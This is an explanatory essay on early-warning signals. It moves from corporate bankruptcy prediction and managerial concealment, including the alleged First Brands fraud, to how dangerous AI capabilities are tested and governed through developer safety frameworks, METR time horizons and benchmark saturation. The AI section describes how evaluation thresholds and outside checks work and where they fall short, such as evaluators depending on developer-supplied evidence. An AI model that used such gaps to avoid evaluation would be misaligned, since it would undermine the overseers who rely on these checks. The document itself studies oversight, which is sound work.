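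KPMG stood by its report. It said it had considered everything it knew on the day it signed, and that an audit could not account for later market events and management decisions. The rule partly supports KPMG, since a failure soon after a clean report doesn't prove the audit was bad. Investors hadn't seen the run coming either. The bank's shares had already fallen far below their 2021 peak, but they lost 60% of their remaining value on 9 March alone.

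The defence is less persuasive about the weaknesses the bank already had in February. More than 90% of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried. To pay them all, the bank would have had to sell its bonds at a loss that would have used up nearly all its equity.

It is harder to decide what KPMG should have done about them. A going-concern paragraph on 24 February might well have started the run that day, in which case it would have given depositors no more time to act than the bank's own announcement did. An auditor in that position might do more good by privately telling the bank's regulators. Under the revised ISA 570, an auditor considering a going-concern warning must check whether the law requires or allows a report to an outside authority.

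Ciferi's *ISA 570 (Revised 2024)* mentions Silicon Valley Bank and Carillion when explaining why the international standard changed. Carillion, a British contractor, collapsed in 2018, months after a clean audit opinion. But KPMG audited Silicon Valley Bank under the US standard, and the US going-concern rule that applied in February 2023 is still in force.

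## What managers report as their company fails

Accounts, share prices and audit opinions all depend partly on what managers tell outsiders. Managers are usually the first to know that a company is in trouble, and they have reasons to keep quiet. *Do differences in financial reporting attributes impair the predictive ability of financial ratios...?* (Beaver, Correia and McNichols, 2012) lists several: supporting the share price, borrowing more cheaply, earning a bonus, holding off creditors and avoiding being fired.

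### Three things called denial

When a company fails soon after its chief executive sounded confident, people often say that the executive was in denial. That can mean *sincere overoptimism*, where managers believe a forecast that the evidence doesn't support, or *deliberate concealment*, where they know that things are worse than they report. The confidence may also have been *reasonable when expressed*, and the company was unlucky.

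A researcher who studies only failed companies can mistake bad luck for denial. Suppose 100 troubled companies each have an 80% chance of surviving the year, and all 100 chief executives reasonably say they expect their companies to survive. About 20 of the companies will fail anyway, and a researcher who looks only at those will find that every chief executive was confident. To show overoptimism, the researcher would have to include the survivors and find that far fewer than 80 of the 100 companies survived.

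Even that would not show whether the managers believed what they said. Internal records are the best evidence, especially a second set of figures that contradicts the published ones. Managers' own investments can also be evidence. An executive who buys the company's shares while praising its prospects probably means it, although one who sells may just need the money.

Without such records, researchers can check whether managers are more optimistic when they are less likely to be caught. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that when investors found it harder to detect bias in earnings forecasts, financially distressed firms issued more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones. Sincere optimism shouldn't depend on whether anyone can check it, so this suggests some of the bias was deliberate. But a company that outsiders find hard to forecast may also be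 hard for its own managers to forecast, so more of their optimism could be sincere.

Investors seem to allow for some of this bias. Rogers and Stocken found that the immediate reaction of share prices to good-news forecasts, but not to bad-news ones, varied with the bias expected from the managers' incentives.

### Profits without cash

Managers can make their accounts look better without inventing sales, because profit depends partly on judgement. Profit includes *accruals*, which are amounts a company has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. For example, a company that ships $10 million of goods on credit in December records the sale immediately and collects the money the next year. Managers can therefore report a higher profit without bringing in more cash if they hurry shipments out before the year-end or assume that every customer will pay.

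Rosner (2003), in *Earnings Manipulation in Failing Firms*, looked for signs of earnings manipulation in about 2,500 observations of 293 bankrupt American firms. The signs were clearest in firms that had not looked distressed beforehand. As these firms approached bankruptcy, they recorded significantly larger profit-raising accruals than the comparison firms. Their sales, unsold goods and unpaid customer bills grew more, while their cash flow got worse. Bankrupt firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had punished for fraud showed the same pattern.

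The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove fraud. When customers stop paying, a company has more unpaid invoices and less cash, even if its managers report honestly. Selection also matters, because bankrupt firms that had looked healthy will tend to be the ones whose accruals raised their reported earnings, whatever the reason for those accruals.

Rosner found signs that auditors had made firms reverse earlier overstatements in the years when the auditors expressed going-concern doubts. If managers overstate profits until the auditor objects, financial ratios deteriorate just as the auditor's own warning appears, so anyone relying on them gets no extra notice.

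### What restated accounts do to a forecast

Companies sometimes have to correct accounts they have already published, which is called a *restatement*. Beaver and colleagues used restatements to test how much unreliable accounts damage bankruptcy forecasts. Their data covered US listed companies from 1962 to 2002, excluding financial firms and utilities. Of 135,455 annual observations, 1,251 were the last before a bankruptcy.

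The study compared three models. The accounting model used profits, debts and whether the company had made a loss. The market model used the company's size, past share return and volatility. The combined model used all of these. A model "correctly classified" a bankruptcy if it had ranked the company among the riskiest 30% beforehand, so random guessing would correctly classify about 30% of bankruptcies.

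| Last accounts before bankruptcy | Bankruptcies | Accounting model | Market model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not restated | 1,140 | 82% | 83% | 91% |
| Later restated | 111 | 50% | 64% | 68% |

The combined model missed 9% of bankruptcies among companies that did not restate their accounts and 32% among those that later did. With only 111 restated cases, the 32% could easily be nine points too high or too low, but even 23% is well above 9%. The market model also did worse on restated accounts, so investors had not fully allowed for the errors in them. Snyder (2013) gives the example of a firm that records revenue too early or fraudulently. The firm looks profitable, so the model assigns it a lower risk.

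Beaver and colleagues also estimated separate weights for the restated accounts, in case different ratios mattered for those companies. This raised the combined model's score only from 68% to 70%, so the main problem was probably the figures that went into the model.

The 91% is less impressive given how many false alarms come from flagging 30% of companies. The published counts imply that only about 2.6% of the flagged companies with unrestated accounts went bankrupt in the following year. Among flagged companies with restated accounts, the figure was almost 13%, even though the model missed more failures in that group. The difference comes from the base rates, since bankruptcy followed 5.4% of the restated accounts and 0.9% of the others.

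Nobody could have used restated accounts to predict bankruptcy, even though they look like a strong warning, because outsiders may not learn which accounts were wrong until several years later. Bankruptcy also exposes errors, because lawyers and regulators then go through the books. Beaver and colleagues found some of their cases through shareholder lawsuits, and Dechow et al. (2011) point out that companies facing such lawsuits are disproportionately those whose share prices have collapsed. Some of the link between restatement and bankruptcy must therefore exist because a company's failure led people to discover the errors.

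A restatement does not show that anyone lied. Dechow et al. note that many restatements correct mistakes that may have been unintentional. They use the word "misstatement" even when the SEC's allegations imply fraud, because companies and managers typically neither admit nor deny guilt.

Beaver and colleagues' second test relied less on hindsight. They estimated the accruals that a company's sales growth would normally produce in its industry that year, and treated any remaining accruals as a sign of managers' discretion. The combined model correctly classified 92% of bankruptcies among companies whose discretionary accruals were in the middle 80%, but only 75% among those in the highest tenth.

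However, it also scored 75% in the lowest tenth, which includes companies that reported bad news by writing down their assets heavily. If inflated profits were the only problem, those companies should have been no harder to predict than average. Extreme accruals in either direction may simply be common in unusual businesses.

### Why accounts became less useful

Over the forty years, the share of bankruptcies that the accounting model correctly classified fell by about ten percentage points per decade. The combined model's share fell by about four points per decade, and the market model's showed no significant trend. Share prices therefore made up for only some of the lost information.

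Manipulation is only one possible cause. Companies also spent more on research and development, which accounting rules mostly treat as an immediate cost. A drug company that spends $500 million on a promising treatment reports a lower profit and no new asset, so it looks weaker than it is. Losses also became more common, and by 2002 more than half of NASDAQ companies were losing money.

| Group of companies | Accounting model | Market model | Combined model |
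|---|---|---|---|
| No research spending | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| Moderate research spending | 90% | 87% | 93% |
| Highest tenth for research spending relative to sales | 63% | 73% | 71% |
| Profitable | 78% | 83% | 90% |
| Loss-making | 71% | 61% | 75% |
| Liabilities greater than assets in the accounts | 30% | 55% | 55% |

Beaver and colleagues estimated that a loss made bankruptcy about ten times as likely, other things being equal. But among loss-making companies, the size of the loss did not help predict bankruptcy. The model rated loss-making companies as riskier than profitable ones, but was less reliable at predicting which loss-making companies would fail. Oberhößel's sample suggested that many loss-making companies may be young ones that investors are happy to finance.

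The accounting model did no better than guessing for the companies in the last row of the table. On paper, they owed more than their assets were worth, yet investors still placed some value on their shares. The accounts may have left out valuable assets, or investors may have been paying for the chance of a recovery, which would fit Merton's option theory.

Restatements, large accruals, research spending and losses all became more common over the same decades, so Beaver and colleagues could not say how much each contributed to the decline. The choice of companies also matters. Their 2005 study, which Gardiner describes, left out NASDAQ companies and found only a small, statistically insignificant decline in the usefulness of accounts. The decline may have ended, since Correia found that accounting models' predictive power has been stable in recent decades.

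### Bad news that waits

Managers can also mislead without publishing anything false, by delaying bad news. Douglas Skinner found in 1994 that about three quarters of companies with large negative earnings news gave no warning before they reported it.

Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, used share prices to look for delays in disclosing bad news. Suppose a piece of good news is worth 6% of a company's share price. If managers hint at it for weeks, the price may already have risen 4% before the announcement, leaving a rise of only 2%. If they keep equally bad news secret, the price falls the full 6% when they announce it. A larger reaction to bad news than to good news is therefore a sign that managers withheld the bad news.

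Kothari and colleagues found this pattern in dividend announcements and in managers' earnings forecasts. According to *The Effect of News*, a review of the study, the difference shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule of 2000 that stopped companies from telling favoured investors important news first. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that bad news came out sooner. The difference could also have shrunk because managers could no longer leak good news, so prices rose more on the day they announced it.

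The method also assumes that investors react correctly to what they learn. If they panic at bad news, prices will fall further even when managers have reported it promptly.

Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019) tried a different method in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* because earlier studies had disagreed. They couldn't see what managers knew, so they estimated it from *short selling*, which is betting that a share price will fall. Unusually heavy short selling suggests that a company has bad news it hasn't published. The heavier this short selling was, the less bad news managers disclosed.

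Managers may also hold back bad news until the whole market is falling. Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer built a mathematical model in which executives do this and then "confess", as Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Peter DeMarzo* describes it. If the model is right, some of the extra profit warnings during a crisis reveal problems that began long before it, and a lack of warnings in good times is only weak evidence that companies are healthy.

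These studies cover companies in general, so although they show that managers tend to hold back bad news, they don't measure how many bankruptcies outsiders miss as a result. Any organisation that chooses which results to publish, including an AI developer testing its own models, could have the same tendency.

### Late accounts

Outsiders can at least see when managers delay their accounts, and Bosman suggested that the delay may itself be a warning. Ohlson's work on publication dates showed why researchers must not treat late accounts as if they had arrived on time.

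In *Bankruptcy Risk, Its Financial Determinants and Reporting Delays*, Lukason and Camacho-Miñano (2019) studied 698,189 annual reports for 2000 to 2014 from Estonian companies, most of them small and private. The companies had six months from the end of their financial year to file. Those with less cash, lower profits or a higher estimated risk of bankruptcy were more likely to miss the deadline, but how much debt they had made no difference.

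Late filing is still a poor warning by itself, because 35% of the Estonian reports were late. If 1% of companies fail in a year, only 2.9% of late filers would fail even if every failing company had filed late. The meaning of a delay can also change. In the early 2000s more than half of Estonian companies sometimes missed the deadline, but the share dropped to about a third after the country introduced digital filing and checked more carefully.

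Lukason and Camacho-Miñano measured risk with a formula based on the companies' own accounts, so they showed that companies with weak accounts file late. They did not test whether a delay predicts bankruptcy among companies whose accounts look equally good. They also had to leave out companies that never filed, some of which were insolvent, so they may have understated the link between risk and late filing. Earlier studies they cite found that delays helped predict failure.

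A delay may mean that managers are hiding something, but Edward Altman and colleagues suggested in 2010 that it could also be a by-product of financial trouble or the result of a dispute with the auditor. A lender can decide whether to ask questions without knowing which explanation is true.

### What managers write

Managers of failing companies may also write about different subjects than managers of surviving ones. In 1990 Richard D'Aveni and Ian MacMillan compared executives' letters to shareholders at 57 bankrupt companies with those at 57 similar companies that survived. When demand fell, executives of the surviving companies wrote more about customers and markets, while executives of the failing companies wrote more about internal matters, suppliers and creditors.

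D'Aveni and MacMillan saw this as evidence that failing managers ignore or deny a crisis. But creditors call a company close to bankruptcy every day, so its executives may have no choice but to write about them. A letter to shareholders is also public relations, so it shows what executives chose to discuss, which may not be what worried them.

US companies must include a section in their annual reports in which managers discuss the year's results. William Mayew, Mani Sethuraman and Mohan Venkatachalam found in 2015 that the tone of this section, together with managers' own statements about whether the company could stay in business, helped to predict bankruptcy. This held after they accounted for financial ratios, share prices and the auditor's opinion.

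Zhang and colleagues' list of distress phrases also improved forecasts, which is more evidence that managers do not hide everything. American law requires managers to disclose serious doubts about their company's survival, and shareholders may sue them if they don't. An admission of trouble in an annual report is therefore probably more informative than an expression of confidence.

### Do companies fail in stages?

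William Weitzel and Ellen Jonsson offered a general account of decline in 1989. They divided it into five stages:

1. **Blinded.** Managers fail to notice changes that threaten the company.
2. **Inaction.** The problems become visible, but managers do nothing about them.
3. **Faulty action.** Managers act, but they choose badly or carry out their plans badly.
4. **Crisis.** The company has a last chance to change radically.
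5. **Dissolution.** The company can no longer recover and closes, quickly or slowly.

A company can recover at any point before dissolution, but the longer it waits, the more drastic the changes it needs. If outsiders could identify a company's stage of decline, they would know whether to send better information, demand a decision or prepare for collapse.

The obvious objection is that people assign the stages after they know the outcome. Suppose two struggling retailers each borrow heavily to open new stores, and one recovers while the other goes bankrupt. People will call the first retailer's plan a bold turnaround and the second's "faulty action", even though the plans were the same. The "blinded" stage has a similar problem, because a manager who ignores a threat looks sensible if the threat later disappears.

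Beaver and colleagues' data show that most companies that looked weak were not bound to go bankrupt. Their combined model placed about 40,600 annual observations in the riskiest 30%. Only 2.8% of these came just before a bankruptcy, and another 11% came from earlier years of companies that eventually went bankrupt. The other 86% came from companies that did not go bankrupt during the study, though some of those may have failed later or sold themselves to a competitor.

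The companies that went bankrupt had often looked weak in earlier years, but not consistently. In the years before their last accounts, the model ranked them in the riskiest 30% only 44% of the time, compared with 28% for companies that did not go bankrupt. An early stage of decline may exist, but it is hard to tell apart from an ordinary bad year.

In a fair test, people would assign companies to stages using only documents from the time, without knowing which companies survived. Researchers would then check whether the stages improved on a forecast from financial ratios. They have done little work of this kind. *A review of the limitations of financial failure prediction research* criticises the field for relying on snapshots of companies' accounts and rarely studying how failure develops. *Can Failure Process Information Improve Bankruptcy Prediction?* (2025), which uses Finnish companies,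 also notes that most models use ratios from the last accounts before bankruptcy. Weitzel and Jonsson's stages are therefore a useful list of ways managers can go wrong, but they shouldn't be used to predict when a company will reach each stage.

### First Brands

First Brands, an American maker of car parts such as Fram filters and Autolite spark plugs, went bankrupt in September 2025. According to CBS News, Patrick James founded it in 2013 and expanded it partly by buying other businesses with borrowed money. The company reported annual sales of about $5 billion, but when it filed for bankruptcy it had $12 million in the bank and more than $9 billion of liabilities, and more than $2 billion was unaccounted for.

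In *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that fraud had kept the company going since at least 2018. The charges are against James and his brother Edward, a senior executive. Both men have pleaded not guilty, and everything in the next four paragraphs about how the scheme worked is an allegation.

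First Brands sold its customers' unpaid invoices to finance companies, which is a common and legal way to get cash early. But some were for sales that never happened, some showed inflated amounts, and the company had pledged others more than once. A finance company that saw only its own invoices could not tell that a competitor had bought the same ones.

Selling fake invoices is an expensive way to borrow, because no customer will ever pay them. Suppose a company sells $100 million of fake invoices, due in three months, for $95 million. When they fall due, it has to repay $100 million, so it sells $105 million of new ones. After a year of this, it has $123 million of fake invoices outstanding, although it only had $95 million to spend. The scheme has to keep growing to repay earlier lenders, so it collapses when new lenders hesitate.

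The company also hid loans. Businesses that Patrick James owned borrowed money to buy First Brands' inventory and pledged it as security, even though First Brands had already pledged it to its main lenders. The loans did not appear on First Brands' balance sheet. James sent the money through other companies so that it looked like payments from customers. If this is true, it would have made the cash flow look larger and the debt look smaller in Beaver's best ratio, cash flow divided by debt.

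Employees also kept "bridge" files, which set the true accounts beside the manipulated ones. Such files would be strong evidence of concealment, since people who believed the published figures would not need a second set. The files alone would not show who gave the orders.

First Brands was a private company, so outsiders had few prices to watch and no share price from which to calculate a distance to default. At least one large investor, Apollo Global Management, bet against First Brands' debt and profited from the collapse, according to Parlato (2026), in *Who Really Killed First Brands, Part 4*. But investors bet against many companies that survive, and one investor's bet does little to warn other lenders who don't know about it or the reasons for it.

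Lenders got a clearer signal in 2025, when First Brands tried to refinance its debts or find a buyer. Prosecutors say both efforts failed because the company could not supply the financial information that prospective lenders and buyers wanted. It filed for bankruptcy on 28 September. The missing information, like late accounts, was a warning that lenders could notice without detecting the false figures. It helped those who had not yet lent, but it came too late for lenders whose money the company had already spent.

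Patrick James resigned in early October 2025. In January 2026 Peter Brumbergs pleaded guilty to taking part in the scheme and agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. Three days later, prosecutors announced the charges against the James brothers. Global Trade Review's *US prosecutors file criminal charges against First Brands founder* reports that these were the first formal accusations against the brothers, four months after the bankruptcy. The brothers pleaded not guilty in February, and the judge set a trial date of 13 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026).

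By late June, two executives had confessed, but it was still disputed whether Patrick James had directed the fraud or just owned First Brands (Parlato, 2026, *Who Really Killed First Brands Pt 5*). In July, the company's new chief executive gave evidence about the alleged fraud to the bankruptcy court (Wells, 2026, *New First Brands CEO Details Alleged Fraud in Bankruptcy Court*).

By late August 2026 a Texas judge had rejected First Brands' Chapter 11 reorganisation plan and ordered a Chapter 7 liquidation, as Law360's *First Brands Judge Rejects Ch. 11 Plan, Turns Case To Ch. 7* reports. The company had proposed to pay the costs of the bankruptcy with money it hoped to win in future lawsuits, and the judge ruled that this was not feasible.

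## Early warnings of dangerous AI capabilities

An AI model has no financial accounts or share price, so most warnings about its abilities come from testing it. Developers do much of this testing, and outside groups do some, including METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their models. Like a financial ratio, a test result describes only the present. Somebody has to decide which level of ability is dangerous and what to do when a model reaches it.

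### What the indicators measure

In a hacking test, a model has to find a flaw in a piece of software or turn a known flaw into a working attack. Biology tests rely more on questions, such as why a laboratory procedure failed, because letting a model try to make a pathogen would be dangerous. Tests of AI research ability include tasks such as training a small language model as quickly as possible. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that these tests matter because all the other dangerous capabilities could arrive very quickly if AI speeds up AI research.

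Such tests show what a model can do by itself. Researchers run trials to find out how much it helps people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly gave some of them Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and others the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Without random assignment, the keenest researchers might have chosen the newer model and made it look better than it is. But this was a pilot with a single task, and because nobody worked without AI, it doesn't show how much either model helped overall.

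Tests and trials need a model that already exists, so warnings about models that nobody has built yet can only come from trend lines, which extend past results, and forecasts, which add someone's judgement about whether the trend will continue.

### From a test result to a threshold

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how a threshold should work. A developer picks a measurable sign of risk and a measurable sign that its safeguards are effective, and links them with an if-then rule. For example, if a model can guide a beginner through most steps of growing a virus, the filter on its answers must stop 99.9% of attempts to get that guidance. If the developer can't meet the safeguard condition, it should pause. The risk condition should also include a safety margin, because a dangerous ability can appear unexpectedly.

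Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, is looser than that. It works roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic's staff, and outside testers where appropriate, measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The policy sets no pass mark. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.
2. The company's experts draft a Risk Report, which has to discuss whether they believe any model has crossed one.
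3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. They then inform the board and a separate trust.
4. If a model has crossed a threshold, Anthropic applies the protections planned for it. The lowest biological threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The protections for it include filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the model.

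The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI starts with automated tests. If the results suggest that a model may have reached High, staff can investigate further, for example by bringing in human experts. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

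Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, uses the early warning alert described earlier. When the alert goes off, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response.

The table compares safety margins and the timing of tests. "Effective compute" means the computing power used in training, adjusted for gains in the methods' efficiency.

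| Framework | Safety margin | When the developer tests again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold buffer | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months of other improvements |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Informal estimate of further progress | After a fourfold rise, or six months of other improvements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases |
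| OpenAI, April 2025 | No number | For each new frontier model it plans to release |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Alert set early enough to cover the gap between tests | Aim of every sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Same kind of alert | "Regularly", with no fixed interval |

Anthropic said it made the changes because testing every three months had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods, and because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The second reason is hard to dispute, since the sixfold buffer was never based on data, but an outsider could at least check whether Anthropic had kept to it. Six months is also a long gap between tests at the current pace of progress, enough for METR's main measure of ability, described below, to triple.

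The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version promises a delay only in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, though the company says it might pause in other cases.

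One of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated research, does contain a number. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches "double the rate" Anthropic would otherwise expect. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). The doubled rate must also be twice the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. AI must be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

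Progress may already be close to that threshold. METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The central estimate is at Anthropic's threshold, but the true figure could be well above or below it.

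Outsiders can't do much to settle the question. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if the overall pace of progress is steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

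### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend line in AI uses *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

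OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to a comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points fix the curve, with β at about 0.56, and imply that GPT-5 would succeed at about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. A user who needs GPT-5 to succeed 80% of the time, rather than 50%, can give it tasks only about a fifth as long.

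The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need, not by how long a model works on it, since models usually finish much faster. The person in this comparison is new to the project, such as a freelancer, and would be slower than an experienced employee.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months.

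The next table compares the measurements with what a forecaster starting from one hour in March 2025 would have predicted. The last column uses a doubling time of four months, which *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives for METR's earlier chart. The two Claude Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence), an essay by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR.

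| Model and release | Measured horizon | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 5 hours | 2.2 hours | 4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Best public models, November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks | 7.2 hours | 32 hours |

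The horizon METR measured grew from one hour to 27 in 20 months, which is a doubling every 4.2 months. Anyone who relied on the seven-month doubling trend would have expected a horizon about a quarter as long.

The last two rows don't fit METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizon rose from 12 hours to 27 in nine months, and at that rate it would double in almost eight months. The most likely explanation is that the figures aren't comparable. METR changed the tasks between the two estimates, and the true horizon for Opus 4.6 could have been from 5.3 to 66 hours.

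Other researchers have checked METR's calculations and found the speed of growth more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR consistently timed people who were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

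The gain in ability represented by a doubling of the time horizon depends on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. All the growth since March 2025 has been above the easy range of 2 to 30 minutes, so crossing that range can't explain the recent acceleration.

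### Why measurement is getting harder

In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set of tasks then in use, had raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, the task length at which its estimated success rate is 50% is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once.

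Adding longer tasks to a benchmark is expensive because people have to be timed doing them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow from 27 hours to more than 32 within a month.

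Cotra raises a more basic problem. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide among several people, while an hour of debugging is almost impossible to split. A team of AI agents might therefore complete a month-long project even if none of them could do a month's work alone. The time one person would need would then no longer be a good measure of difficulty, and time horizons could jump.

Some work cannot be marked automatically. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The newest models were still "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

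Results from ordinary workplaces suggest that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two had the highest scores on its capabilities index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times those Google found. These ratios show that it is misleading to read a 27-hour horizon as "AI can do three days of my job", but they don't show that METR measured anything wrongly, because they compare different kinds of task.

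A rising time horizon on METR's chart is stronger evidence of dangerous capabilities in hacking than in biology. Hacking is quite similar to the tasks on the chart because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. Growing a pathogen is less similar because it depends on manual skill and on judging ambiguous results.

As tests get too easy, outside evaluators also depend more on what the developer tells them. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR relied partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic when it judged that the model was roughly on trend and probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up, based mainly on a questionnaire that Anthropic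 filled in, an interview with Anthropic's researchers, and one task. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. Auditors also rely on management for information, but they have the legal right to see the company's financial records.

### How much notice the indicators gave

A test gives information about AI progress only while models can solve some of its problems but not others, and that period can be short. When Tier 4, the hardest section of Epoch AI's advanced mathematics test FrontierMath, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the section saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

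Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that a higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. A small rise in the score could reflect a large jump in ability, or the reverse, so a score of 50% would not have meant that models were halfway to any particular level of ability. Bankruptcy models built on matched samples had a related weakness, but researchers could correct it because they knew the true failure rate.

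Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a capability arriving early. Because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and judged that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

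A company that had used the trend to plan its defences would have expected attacks of this quality around November. Anthropic's tests caught the jump before general release, and the restriction gave defenders some time. But only about two months later, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The tests were therefore a leading indicator of harm but a lagging indicator of the capability, because the model already had the ability when Anthropic measured it. Such tests give useful warning only if the developer runs them before release and keeps the model secure in the meantime. Trend lines could give earlier warning, but in this case the trend was late.

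Warnings could come late again in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in these two fields, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. It found no acceleration on another test, which models took without outside tools, though there was little earlier data to compare with.

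The public gets warnings later than developers do. METR usually takes at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and its May 2026 list had no figures for recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September but were published on 9 November, 47 days later. As Ohlson showed with company accounts, a study of lead times should measure them from the publication date.

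### Forecasts and what happened

Many forecasts of AI capability have been published, but only a few, including the four below, are precise enough to score. The first comes from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. SWE-bench is a test in which models repair real software.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
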